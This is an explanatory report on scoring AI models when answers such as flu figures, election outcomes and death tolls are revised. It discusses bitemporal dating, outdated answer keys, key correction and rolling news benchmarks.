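# Evaluating models against ground truth that keeps moving

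## What does it mean for a correct answer to move?

A benchmark is a set of questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems, with an answer key for scoring the responses. This method relies on correct answers staying correct. Answers about death tolls, case counts, growth figures and disputed elections often do not, because authorities publish an early answer, replace it later and sometimes never settle on a final one. Anyone scoring such questions has to decide which published answer counts as correct, and as of what date.

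Flu figures in the United States can change after they are first published. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, asks doctors and clinics to report each week how many of their patients came in with flu-like symptoms, and publishes the share for ten regions. Region 2 consists of New Jersey, New York, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017) report in *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* that CDC first published a share of 6.2% for Region 2 in the third week of 2015, revised it to 5.6% the next week, and eventually reached a final, stable value of 5.0%.

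CDC recalculated the share for the third week of January with fuller data because some providers had sent their reports late, not because anything about the week itself had changed. Epidemiologists use the term "backfill" for late reports that change already published counts. CDC's *2014-2015 Influenza Season Week 3 ending January 24, 2015* (2015) opens with the warning "All data are preliminary and may change as more reports are received."

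Suppose a benchmark asks for that share and a system answers 6.2%. On the day of the first report, this is the only official answer. By the autumn, the official figure is 5.0%, so the same answer is 1.2 percentage points too high. Allowing a margin of error may not fix this. Farrow and colleagues counted how often predictions came within 10%, 20% or more of the truth, which they took to be the version CDC published in week 35 of the year, 15 weeks after the end of the flu season. Measured against 5.0%, CDC's first figure is 24% too high, so a system that repeated it would be marked wrong at both the 10% and 20% margins. CDC's second figure is 12% too high, so it would still be marked wrong at the 10% margin.

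### Five ways for an answer to move

Late reports are only one reason for an answer to move, and the repair depends on the reason.

A correct answer can move because the world changes. Andy Burnham took office as British prime minister on 20 July 2026, according to Times of Oman's *UK* (2026). From that day, an answer key that named his predecessor as the current prime minister was wrong, though the old name is still correct for the earlier period. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) shows that an outdated key marks up-to-date responses wrong. This is one reason some researchers run a rolling benchmark, whose questions or answers they replace on a schedule.

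When a record is revised, the event is over and only the account of it changes. The flu figure is one example, and employment statistics are another. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, describes an estimate for January that has one value in February, another in March and a substantially different one after the statistical agency's annual overhaul. Revisions can also shift dates. Farrow and colleagues point out that even after a flu season has visibly peaked, backfill may still move the peak to another week.

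A correct answer can also change because a definition changes. In 2015, a visit counted as flu-like illness if the patient had a fever with a cough or sore throat and no known cause other than influenza. The CDC dropped the last condition starting with the 2021–22 season. A patient with a fever, a cough and a positive test for another virus would be counted today but would not have been in January 2015. Neither count is wrong, but we can't properly answer whether region 2 had more flu-like illness in 2015 or 2025 without specifying which definition to use.

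Other questions have no answer yet. Sweden voted on 13 September 2026, and the preliminary count gave 176 of 349 seats to the four parties around the Social Democrat Magdalena Andersson and 173 to the four parties of the sitting prime minister, Ulf Kristersson. Cole (2026), in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*, describes Andersson as the favourite to become prime minister. A hasty evaluator could have entered her name in the answer key in September. But more than two months of talks failed, the Centre Party changed sides, and parliament approved Kristersson for another term on 30 November, as Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026) reported. The resolution of a forecasting question is the decision that fixes its outcome for scoring. The question of who would lead Sweden's next government could not be resolved before 30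 November, and the seat count was a poor substitute because the new coalition holds only 136 seats.

Finally, the answer key may be wrong from the day it is published. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected edition of a benchmark of questions about long documents, describes a question about Amazon's return allowance, which fell from 156 to 62 between 2016 and 2017. The change is −60.3%, but the original key omitted the minus sign. The new edition also corrects 16 incomplete answers and 14 questions that had been marked unanswerable although the document contained the answer. Someone who only compares the two editions cannot tell such corrections from changes in the facts.

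One question can fall under several of these headings. The answer to "How common is flu-like illness in region 2?" changes with the season. Even for a fixed week, backfill keeps changing the answer for a while, and before CDC publishes anything, there is no official answer. Comparing that week with one from a recent winter is difficult because the definition of flu-like illness has changed. Someone writing an answer key in 2016 who copied 6.2% from the original report made a mistake, because CDC had already replaced the figure.

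A wrong answer also doesn't show what went wrong. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) examines a question about the income limit for parents in Oklahoma in July 2025 under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 41% of the federal poverty level, which is wrong for Oklahoma. But 41% is the current limit in Iowa, Oklahoma's own limit for 2018, and Oklahoma's limit for 2022 under another convention for disregarding part of a person's income. The model may have confused two states, recalled an old rule or applied a different definition.

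The ambiguity is common. When Feng compared the wrong answers of nine models only with the rules of other states, 58.6% of them looked like confusions between states. After Feng added each state's own past and alternative figures to the reference set, confusion between states was the only explanation for just 33.1%. Much of the drop is mechanical, since a longer list of candidates produces more coincidental matches. Even with the answers shuffled at random among the states, the share fell by about 15 points. The remaining 10 points or so suggest that many wrong answers are related to the right state's own records. The rate of "outdated" answers an evaluator reports therefore depends partly on how many old figures the reference set contains, which the evaluator may not notice.

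### The two dates of a fact

Feng addresses this by indexing each reference answer by quantity, jurisdiction, time and definition, and counting a response as correct only if it equals the value at the question's index. The same number can therefore be correct in one context and wrong in another. However, the scheme has only one time coordinate, and a figure that is subject to revision needs two.

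The reference period is the time that a fact or figure describes, here 18 to 24 January 2015. The publication date is the day a given value became available. The 6.2%, 5.6% and 5.0% figures have the same reference period but different publication dates.

In *Temporal Databases*, Snodgrass and Ahn (1985) distinguished valid time, when something holds in the world, from transaction time, when the information entered the database. Their example follows a university teacher called Merrie. In December 1973 the database records a promotion from instructor to full professor. In February 1974 the staff notice that the promotion was only to assistant professor, and they correct the entry. If someone asks in August what Merrie's rank was in January, the right answer is assistant professor if they mean the actual rank, as far as is now known, and full professor if they mean the rank the database showed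 in January.

Later in the example, the answer changes without any error. In December 1978 Merrie is promoted to associate professor, effective the previous June. Merrie's rank for October 1978 is therefore assistant professor based on what was known in November, but associate professor based on what was known from December on.

Snodgrass and Ahn compare a database that keeps only transaction time to a pile of old pay slips. The slips show what the payroll office believed each month, and nobody can amend them afterwards. A database that keeps only valid time resembles a current résumé, which gives the whole career as now understood and keeps no record of past mistakes. A file of every version of the résumé, each marked with its date, shows the career both as now understood and as understood at earlier dates. In *The TSQL2 Data Model*, Jensen, Snodgrass and Soo call data models with both times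 bitemporal. *post-graph-rag* (2026), software that looks up documents for language models, stores both times so that an operator can reconstruct what the system would have answered in March, before a restatement came in.

A benchmark can handle many changing answers by tracking only when each fact was true. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates questions automatically from tables that record when each fact started and stopped being true. One question asks which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before 1 May 2019 (Michel Temer). When a new president takes office, someone updates the table and the questions change with it. This mostly works for office holders, but such a table has no column to show when 6.2% was the official flu figure and when 5.6% replaced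 it.

Once a question states both dates, it usually has one answer, or a definite reason for having none:

| Question | Reference period | As known on | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits for flu-like illness, region 2 | not stated | not stated | cannot be marked |
| The same | third week of 2015 | not stated | 6.2%, 5.6% or 5.0% |
| The same | third week of 2015 | day of the first report | 6.2% |
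| The same | third week of 2015 | one week later | 5.6% |
| The same | third week of 2015 | week 35 of 2015 | 5.0% |
| Merrie's rank | January 1974 | January 1974 | full professor |
| Merrie's rank | January 1974 | August 1974 | assistant professor |
| Leader of Sweden's next government | after the 2026 election | 1 November 2026 | not settled |
| The same | after the 2026 election | 30 November 2026 | Ulf Kristersson |

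Each value needs its publication date attached, because the order in which values turn up does not reveal it. Someone collecting flu figures from the web may find 6.2%, then 5.0%, then 6.2% again. The last figure could come from an article quoting the original report, or CDC could have gone back to its first figure. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) proves that a program given only values and their order receives identical input in both situations, so it must get one of them wrong. In Yadav's test on 130 changes drawn from software fixes, a memory system for AI agents answered 98.5% of questions about the current value correctly, but only 10.8% when the old statements were repeated at the end. A rule against reviving retired values brought accuracy back to 97.7%, but it makes the system miss any genuine return to an old value.

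With two dates the rest of the vocabulary falls into place. A vintage is the data as they stood on one particular date. Write *y*(*t*, *d*) for the value that the vintage of day *d* gives for reference period *t*, and let *r* be the day on which the first value for *t* came out. Then:

- the first release is *y*(*t*, *r*), the first value officially published for the period;
- the mature value is *y*(*t*, *r* + *L*), the value in force a fixed time *L* after the first release, with *L* chosen in advance (Ahmed's default is 180 days);
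- the latest value is *y*(*t*, today), where "today" is the day on which the evaluator downloads the data.

A revision is the difference between a later published value and an earlier one for the same reference period. With *L* set at seven days, the region 2 figure has a first release of 6.2% and a mature value of 5.6%, a revision of −0.6 percentage points. The revision from the first release to the stable value is −1.2 points. Evaluators can choose which version to use, but if they use the latest value, two people who download the data in different months may mark the same responses against different keys. Ahmed warns that the earliest record in an archive may be a figure that the agency had already revised many times before the archive began collecting it.

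The publication date also determines what information a system may use in as-of evaluation, which tests a system only with information that was available on the date of its answer. If an evaluator gives a system the 5.0% and asks it to forecast February 2015 as though from late January, the test has hindsight leakage, because the system has information from after its supposed answer date. Clean input data do not fully prevent this, since a model may have learned the later figures in training, as Ahmed notes. The rule matters especially for a nowcast, an estimate of what a recent, still incomplete figure will become. Anyone who said 5.0% for region 2 on the day CDC published 6.2% had made an excellent nowcast, provided they had not seen the later data.

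### How a benchmark marks an answer

An evaluator marks a plain answer by comparing it with the key under a rule fixed beforehand. Feng's rule converts numbers to the source's unit and precision before comparing them, and requires categories and yes-or-no answers to match exactly. Where wording varies too much for such a rule, a second language model can judge the answer, as in Yadav's tests. The system's accuracy is the share of questions marked right. Some benchmarks check more than the answer. Kim and colleagues also verify the dates a model mentions in its explanation. In their tests of models released up to 2024, a correct answer came with a false date in 21.7% of cases on average.

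A question whose outcome is still open calls for a different kind of response. Farrow and colleagues distinguish a prediction, which names a single outcome, from a forecast, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. For example, "Andersson" is a prediction, while "Andersson 60%, Kristersson 30%, someone else 10%" is a forecast. The probabilities show how surprised the forecaster would be by each result.

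The logarithmic score is a common way to grade forecasts. Farrow and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to a range around the true value, so 0 is perfect and higher numbers are worse. In the 2014–15 flu contest, forecasters spread their probability over bins one percentage point wide, and the score counted the bin containing the true value and the nearer of its two neighbours. The national peak that season was 6.002%, so a forecast that gave 0.215 to the 5–6% bin and 0.412 to the 6–7% bin would have scored −ln(0.215 + 0.412) = 0.467.

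Suppose a forecaster had given the same two probabilities for region 2 in the third week of January, and 0.100 to the bin from 4% to 5%. If the key is 6.2% or 5.6%, the bins between 5% and 7% count and the score is again 0.467. If the key is 5.0%, the bins between 4% and 6% count, their probabilities add up to 0.315, and the score worsens to 1.155. A forecaster with no opinion, who spread the probability evenly over twelve bins from 0% to 12%, would have scored 1.79 under any of the three keys.

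## What happens to scores when an answer key goes out of date?

When an answer key is out of date, models lose marks for giving the current answer and gain marks for repeating the old one. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang, McAuley and Xu measured how often this happens on five widely used benchmarks of factual knowledge.

They first had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. In July 2025 they used a program to search the web for the current answer to each one. Eight models then answered the questions, and a language model judged whether any two answers stated the same fact.

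Each question therefore has three answers: *k* in the key, *c* on the web and *m* from the model. Here are five invented questions:

| Question | Key (*k*) | Current answer (*c*) | Model's response (*m*) | Mark under the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of a town | Ruiz | Okafor | Okafor | wrong |
| Coach of a team | Lind | Haas | Lind | right |
| Members of a club | 12 | 12 | 12 | right |
| Holder of a record | Sato | Sato | Berg | wrong |
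| Price of a bus fare | £2 | £3 | £4 | wrong |

Write *n* for the number of time-sensitive questions, and let 1[...] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The three metrics are:

- **Dataset Drift Score** = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*k* ≠ *c*], the share of questions whose key differs from the current answer. The mayor, the coach and the fare have changed, so the score is 3/5, or 60%.
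- **Evaluation Misleading Rate** = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*m* = *c* and *m* ≠ *k*], the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer and loses the mark. This happens only with the mayor, so the rate is 20%.
- **Temporal Alignment Gap** = (1/*n*) Σ (1[*m* = *c*] − 1[*m* = *k*]), the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the key. The model matches the current answer for the mayor and the club, and the key for the coach and the club. Both accuracies are 40%, so the gap is 0.

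The gap can be zero even when some marks are wrong, as it was when the model lost a mark it deserved for the mayor and gained one it didn't deserve for the coach. In general, the gap equals the misleading rate minus the share of questions on which the model gets credit for an outdated answer. This second share, which can be called undeserved credit, has no name in the paper, but readers can calculate it from the published tables.

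The table below shows the reported results. A peer reviewer of *When Benchmarks Age* calculated the last column by multiplying the time-sensitive share by the drift score.

| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive share | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model | Outdated share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% | 8.8% |
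| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% | 3.2% |

An outdated key can also rank models in the wrong order. Llama 3.1 8B matched the outdated key on 70.0% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, and Qwen2.5 14B matched it on 59.1%. Qwen led 63.8% to 57.6% when both were scored against the current answers. The outdated key had wrongly marked Llama correct on 20.0% of the questions and wrongly marked it incorrect on 7.6%.

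### How well do these figures hold up?

The headline range, from 24% to 64% outdated, conflicts with the paper's other tables at both ends. BoolQ, at the high end, consists of yes-or-no questions, so when the key differs from the current answer, any model that answers must match one of them. The drift score should therefore equal the misleading rate plus the undeserved credit. That sum is 27.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and between 26% and 30% for the other seven models, far below the reported 64%. On Natural Questions, at the low end, GPT-4o mini lost deserved marks on 24.1% of the questions and got undeserved credit on another 11.0%. Unless the judging model was very inconsistent, at least 35% of the answers must be outdated, but the paper reports 24%.

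The two doubtful scores, 63.78% and 24.19%, are identical to Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy against current answers on the same two benchmarks, so someone may have copied them from the wrong column. If we instead use about 30% for BoolQ and at least 35% for Natural Questions, the five benchmarks look much more alike, and BoolQ is no longer an extreme case. Roughly a third of the time-sensitive answers had gone out of date.

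All these percentages leave out the questions that are not time-sensitive. The reviewer argued that the share of the whole benchmark is what matters, and for BoolQ the recalculated figure lowers that share from 8.8% to about 4%. Jiang and colleagues replied that the harm occurs only among time-sensitive questions, so including the rest in the average hides it. Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose. A model's overall TriviaQA score hardly suffers, but that score would mislead anyone who wants to know whether the model's knowledge is current.

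The web search also made mistakes. Human reviewers accepted 89.5% of a sample of 105 of its answers. These mistakes mostly make unchanged answers look outdated, because a wrong answer from the web rarely matches the key. If the search is wrong equally often on all questions, the true figure for TriviaQA is about 30% rather than 37%. A mismatch also doesn't show when the key became wrong, since some answers may already have been wrong in 2017.

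It is also unclear what "outdated" means for BoolQ, which its makers designed as a reading test with a passage for each question. One question asks whether viewers have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The key's answer is yes and the passage describes a paid subscription, but by 2025 viewers could watch free with adverts. When Jiang and colleagues added the passages to the questions, GPT-4o mini's alignment gap went from +4.4 to −14.9 points, and six of the other seven models also moved towards the key. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as old text misleading the models. But if the task is to answer from the passage, following it is correct and the key is not outdated.

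The models were small or inexpensive, released between July 2023 and September 2024, and tested against facts from July 2025. Some of their "outdated" answers were therefore correct when the models came out. GPT-4o mini, which gave the most current answers on every benchmark, also had the highest misleading rate on four of the five. This suggests that an old key penalizes models with more current knowledge more heavily.

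*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules. One question asks for the minimum length of preventive treatment for an Aboriginal teenager who has had one episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. Epstein took the answer, ten years or until age 21, from a 2017 review, but the national guideline had reduced the ten years to five in 2020. The benchmark therefore marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current rule and eight correct for giving the outdated one.

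### Correcting a key and marking again

The first step is to find the outdated answers. Epstein's program fetched each source again and checked that the quoted sentence was still there. This catches an edited web page but not a 2017 article that a newer guideline has replaced, because the article stays the same. An audit has to look for newer sources too. *When Benchmarks Age* used web search to do this for 798 Natural Questions items for $49.53, or about six cents each. One in ten of the search's answers was wrong, so it is better suited to flagging questions for a person to check than to rewriting the key. Rolling benchmarks avoid some of this work by replacing the questions.

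Once the key is corrected, an evaluator who has kept the models' responses can mark them again without rerunning the models. Epstein did this on 23 October 2026 and published the result as release 1.4.1. Eighteen of the nineteen models gained the mark; the other had given the right number of years but also declined to answer. Every model's score moved by only 0.7 percentage points, up or down. Epstein's main question was whether the leading model measurably falls short of 95% accuracy, and the verdict stayed "undecided". But after the correction, it would have taken two further wrong keys among the leader's right answers to change the verdict to "models fail", rather than one.

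Marking old responses again is fair only if the outdated material was not in the prompt and the new answer was already true when the model responded. Epstein had also asked each question with the text of the rule attached, and for the rheumatic fever question that text came from 2017, so those 28 responses could not be used for the corrected edition. The five-year rule met the second condition because it was in force on every day of testing. By contrast, a model that named Andy Burnham's predecessor as British prime minister in June 2026 was right, and its response should not be marked wrong because the key was updated in July.

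The marking software can fail as well. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, marked stored records from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, under several versions of its software. One release changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Applying that release to 800 older attempts changed 77 results, raising some and lowering others, and reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the telecom tasks, the program misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error. Liu advises evaluators to name the software version behind every score and to publish the changes for each task whenever they re-mark old responses.

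For this to work, old versions of the key have to remain available. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI systems that operate computers, never edits a published release. It issues corrections as new releases and compares scores only within one release. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes separate version numbers for tasks, data, models and code in a benchmark of text-representation models. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read medical prescriptions, records the version of the marking rules with each stored result and never pools results from different versions. A key for changing facts also needs a label giving the date for which its answers are correct.

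### Comparing scores across editions

Scores from different editions of a benchmark are hard to compare, even for the same model. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), GPT-4 scored 49% on the original edition of a workplace benchmark and 57% on the corrected one. The editors changed the reference answer or wording of only 8% of the tasks, but other repairs, including looser rules on the order of answers, brought the affected share to about 14%. Comparing GPT-4's old score with a newer model's score on the corrected edition would overstate the newer model's advantage by eight points.

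If the old responses are lost and the old model is no longer available, an evaluator can still compare scores across editions using the questions that did not change. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are the same in both editions, and model A got 70 right on the old edition while model B got 76 right on the new one. If each got 60 of the 80 shared questions right, the whole difference comes from the other 20, where A got 10 and B got 16. B may have done better on those because it knows more or because the new questions are easier.

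Test designers call these shared reference points anchors, and they call converting scores between editions linking. Models that took both editions can also serve as anchors. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty, then adjusts the scale of each question set until the same models' results match across sets. According to *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), individual anchor questions can change in difficulty as long as the difficulty of the set as a whole stays the same. The margin of error of any comparison should include the uncertainty in the conversion.

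Adding a fixed number of points may not be enough to make scores from two versions comparable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared seven systems on two versions of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete. On a logarithmic scale, the gaps between systems differed by about a fifth from one version to the other (a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39). The paper recommends choosing in advance which questions or systems the versions will share, so that they cover the whole range of scores and several families of models.

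Anchor questions, which stay the same from one edition of a benchmark to the next, are mostly about facts that haven't changed, so recent knowledge helps little in answering them. They can show that two models have similar general knowledge, but not which model is more up to date.

### A key that its users can challenge

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, correct the answer key as part of scoring, a procedure they call "audit-then-score". Their benchmark tests programs that check the claims in long, AI-written research reports. For each claim, the key holds a verdict (supported, inconclusive or contradictory) and a written rationale. A new program, the challenger, gives its own verdicts. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it submits its evidence, and an auditor decides whether that evidence is stronger than the existing rationale. The accepted changes go into a new version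 of the key before the challenger receives its score.

Huang and colleagues tried it with doctoral researchers as auditors. Each researcher labelled claims from reports in their own specialty, knowing that some were tests with known answers but not which ones. Huang and colleagues had planted errors in 120 of the 143 test claims. Working alone, the researchers judged 60.8% correctly. They then audited the verdicts of three increasingly strong programs, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

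In the first audit, the program was right on about 73% of the test claims, and the researchers ended up more accurate than either they or the program had been alone. They replaced a wrong verdict with the program's correct one on 22.4% of the claims, and kept a correct verdict when the program was wrong on 13.3%. On 2.8%, they gave up a correct verdict for the program's wrong one.

The audits took less expert work than the original labelling. The number of claims experts had to review fell from 621 in the first round to 361, 247 and 182, and the three audits together took about a third of the experts' time. Checking only a random three-quarters of the disputes would have given almost the same final accuracy, 89.5%.

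The rise to 90.9% may overstate the improvement on ordinary claims. Since 84% of the test claims contained a planted error, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Part of the gain could come from researchers becoming more suspicious. Only 27% of the ordinary claims in the test set were unsupported, so too much suspicion would cause more errors there.

Most of these revisions corrected mistakes that had been in the key from the start, but the procedure also suits answers that change with new evidence. Huang and colleagues give an example from SciFact, an older benchmark of scientific claims. Its key accepts the claim, supported by a 2011 study, that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease,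 which is a broader outcome. With the rationale on file, an auditor can see which study the verdict is based on and whether the newer ones contradict it.

### Does correction favour the challenger?

The auditor checks the key only where a challenger model disagrees with it, so errors that the model shares with the key go unchecked. This can distort a comparison even if the auditor never makes a mistake.

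Suppose an answer key has 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and two systems each give 80 true answers. Both are right on 75 of the 90 questions where the key is correct. On the other ten, system A gives the true answer to five and repeats the key's error on the rest, while system B does the reverse. Both score 80 under the original key. An auditor then checks the key wherever A's answers differ from it, and corrects the five answers that A had right. A rises to 85, because it gains credit for those five and keeps its undeserved credit for repeating the other five errors. B loses its undeserved credit on the corrected questions and still gets no credit for its own five true answers, so it falls to 75, ten points below A, although the two systems are equally accurate.

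Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one. In "discrepancy analysis", they give a further test only to patients whose first two results disagree. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that this produces biased estimates and is typically not recommended. Part of *DeepFact* has this weakness. Huang and colleagues' checking program agreed with SciFact on 84.6% of 188 claims, and after they reviewed the 29 disagreements, they raised the program's estimated accuracy to 94.7%. Because they did not review the 159 agreements, the estimate could only go up.

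Huang and colleagues accept that repeated revision can fit a key to the habits of the challenger and the auditor. They plan to keep monitoring accuracy on the hidden test claims, and to have experts check the key again once revisions have changed more than 5% of its verdicts. The hidden claims are the better safeguard, because a challenger cannot change their answers. No rival program beat the team's own, DeepFact-Eval, on those claims, so its first place does not depend on the revisions. The size of its lead is less certain, because versions of DeepFact-Eval were the challengers in two of the three audits. On the full test set it scored 83.4%, and the best rival scored 69.1%. But being a challenger did not guarantee a high score, since SmolAgents, the challenger in the first audit, scored 68.8%.

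The distortion in the invented example disappears if B can challenge the key too. The auditor then corrects all ten errors, and both systems score 80 again. Errors that every system shares with the key would remain, so an evaluator should also check a random sample of undisputed answers. A more direct solution for published statistics is to have a program compare every entry in the key with the agency's latest release, including entries that no system has challenged.

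## How do rolling benchmarks keep their answers current?

Most news has no agency release that a program can check an answer key against, so people who build benchmarks from the news keep their answers current in other ways. Some keep the same questions and update the answers. Others write new questions for each round or attach a date to every answer.

The death toll of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, makes a good test case for these designs. On 10 February 2026 police believed that 10 people had died. A day later they lowered the number to nine because one victim had survived, according to CTV News' *Active shooter alert issued in Tumbler Ridge BC*. CTV put the correction at the top of its page and left the old sentence, with 10 dead, underneath. An AI system that finds this page in a web search could return either number.

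### The same questions with updated answers

FreshQA, published by Vu and colleagues in 2024, has 600 handwritten questions. The questions stay the same, and its makers update an answer when the fact changes. A question about the Tumbler Ridge toll would keep its wording while its answer changed from 10 to 9. SealQA, from 2025, does the same with about 500 questions, many of them harder. Because the questions are fixed, an evaluator can ask the same one before and after a change to see whether a model has caught up. But someone has to notice every change, and any answer they miss goes out of date.

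Fixed questions are less useful for testing web search because models may be able to answer them without searching. In *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) tested several models without internet access. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 74.3% of FreshQA, including 46.8% of the 154 questions labelled as fast-changing, and 46.5% of a hard subset of SealQA. It answered only 20.5% correctly on LiveNewsBench, the team's own benchmark of recent news.

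Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can answer many questions in the older benchmarks from memory, because many of the answers change slowly and predictably. Part of the gap must have another cause, because LiveNewsBench questions combine facts from several articles and would be harder however old they were. Answering from memory is also not a problem if the purpose of the test is to check whether a system's answers are current.

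### New questions each round

RealTime QA, which Kasai and colleagues introduced in 2022, kept its answers current by replacing its questions each week with about ten new ones from quizzes on news websites such as CNN's. The quiz writers supplied the answers, and a question usually dropped out before its answer could go out of date. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems with access to search scored roughly 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024.

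Ten questions are too few to tell good systems apart. If a system's true accuracy is 80%, its score on ten questions has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so an evaluator has to pool results from many weeks.

Several successors collect their answers automatically or on a larger scale. Suzgun and colleagues mention CDQA, which takes questions from Chinese news and sorts them by how often the answer changes, and DynaQuest, which follows edits to the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) reports that RT-QA, also from 2026, uses programs to collect answers to 320 Chinese questions from live websites. An answer collected this way is as current as the website but no more reliable.

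### How LiveNewsBench produces its questions

LiveNewsBench keeps RealTime QA's principle of new questions and hands most of the writing to language models. The procedure has seven steps:

1. A program takes major events from Wikipedia's Current Events archive, which summarises the news day by day.
2. GPT-4.1 turns each summary into a search query. A search engine looks for articles from about 100 approved news outlets within a 14-day window, from three days before the event to 11 days after it. The program adds the news articles that Wikipedia cites.
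3. The program downloads archived copies, and GPT-4.1 discards articles about other events. An average of 5.3 articles per event remain.
4. GPT-5.1 reads the articles, drafts several questions with answers and picks the best one. Answering it should require facts from more than one article. If the articles do not support a good question, the model can skip the event.
5. GPT-5.1 answers the chosen question again from the same articles, and the program keeps it only if the two answers agree.
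6. GPT-5.1 compares the question with a reworded version of the rules, and the program drops it if it breaks any of them.
7. One of the three researchers accepts or rejects the question without editing it.

In the last step, the researcher rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed every automated check, and stopped after accepting 200. Someone from outside the project judged 100 of the questions, rejected 19% and agreed with the researcher on 92%.

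The release described in the paper has 340 test questions about events in November and December 2025, including the 200 accepted ones. It also has 170 validation questions about October and more than 600 training questions about May to September. The whole release cost about $700. Zhang and colleagues plan to replace the questions every quarter and to continue the human check for at least two years.

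The rejection rate suggests that about 50 of the 340 test questions break a rule. This had little effect on the results. Six models took both the full test and the checked part. Each model's two scores differed by at most 5.1 points, and the ranking stayed the same.

Step 5 can miss errors because GPT-5.1 may misread an article the same way twice. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for the check because other models often failed to find the right answer, so checking with one of them would have removed the hardest questions. The human check is therefore the main protection against repeated errors.

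### Leaving out the facts that may change

The instructions for GPT-5.1 in step 4 rule out most of the questions this report is about. They tell the model to avoid fluctuating statistics and the "number of victims in an event, as these facts might change". The model must also classify its answer as unlikely to change, one that may change in the next few years, or one that may change within a year. The check in step 6 repeats the rule.

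The examples in the instructions show how strict this rule is. A good question asks how many payloads two lunar landers carried when they left Earth on the same rocket in January 2025 (16). A bad one asks how many aid trucks would enter Gaza during the first phase of a ceasefire, partly because the terms of the agreement could change. A question about the death toll in Tumbler Ridge would break the rule even after police had corrected the number.

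The rule makes marking much more reliable because each question has one short answer, and GPT-4.1 only has to decide whether a response matches it. GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's own search tool scored 90% on the 200 checked questions, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that few of the reference answers are wrong. Llama 3.1 8B scored 11%, so the questions still separate strong systems from weak ones.

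But the 90% covers only facts that a language model expected to stay the same. It does not measure whether the system would give nine or 10 deaths for Tumbler Ridge, prefer the correction to the old sentence on the same page, or warn that an early count is provisional. People who follow a disaster in the news need an AI system to get all of this right. Zhang and colleagues say they chose stable answers to make evaluation easier, and they are working on an extension for answers that change as events unfold.

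The rule also depends on a prediction that can fail. Newspapers correct names, times and places as well as numbers. The article window leaves 11 days for corrections to appear, which would have been plenty for Tumbler Ridge. But if a correction comes in the third week, the archived articles still contain the mistake. The systems being tested search the live web weeks or months later, so a system that finds the corrected fact is marked wrong. The procedure has no step for comparing the answers with later reports.

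Suzgun and colleagues, by contrast, include changing facts, such as numbers of victims and evacuees, in their news test, described below. Some researchers keep only the facts that have changed, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues do. EverGreenQA, a benchmark from 2025, tests in several languages whether models can tell questions whose answers change from those whose answers don't.

### Answers with a date attached

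If every answer has a date, a benchmark can include changing facts and still mark them consistently. One way to get dated answers is to compare old copies of Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia. An evaluator can use one copy from well before a model's training data end, one from about the time they end, and one from the day of the test. A fact that is the same in all three counts as stable, one that differs between copies counts as changed, and one that appears only in the newest counts as new. The evaluator cannot tell from this comparison whether a fact really changed or a mistake was corrected.

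Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, object that Wikidata benchmarks mostly cover well-known people and things, which models memorise easily. They build their own benchmark, evolveQA, from dated product announcements by two cloud computing services and dated World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. A language model groups passages about the same detail, writes a question about it and extracts an answer from each relevant document. The researchers then discard questions whose answer never changed. The largest edition has 922 questions, 169 of them from the outbreak reports.

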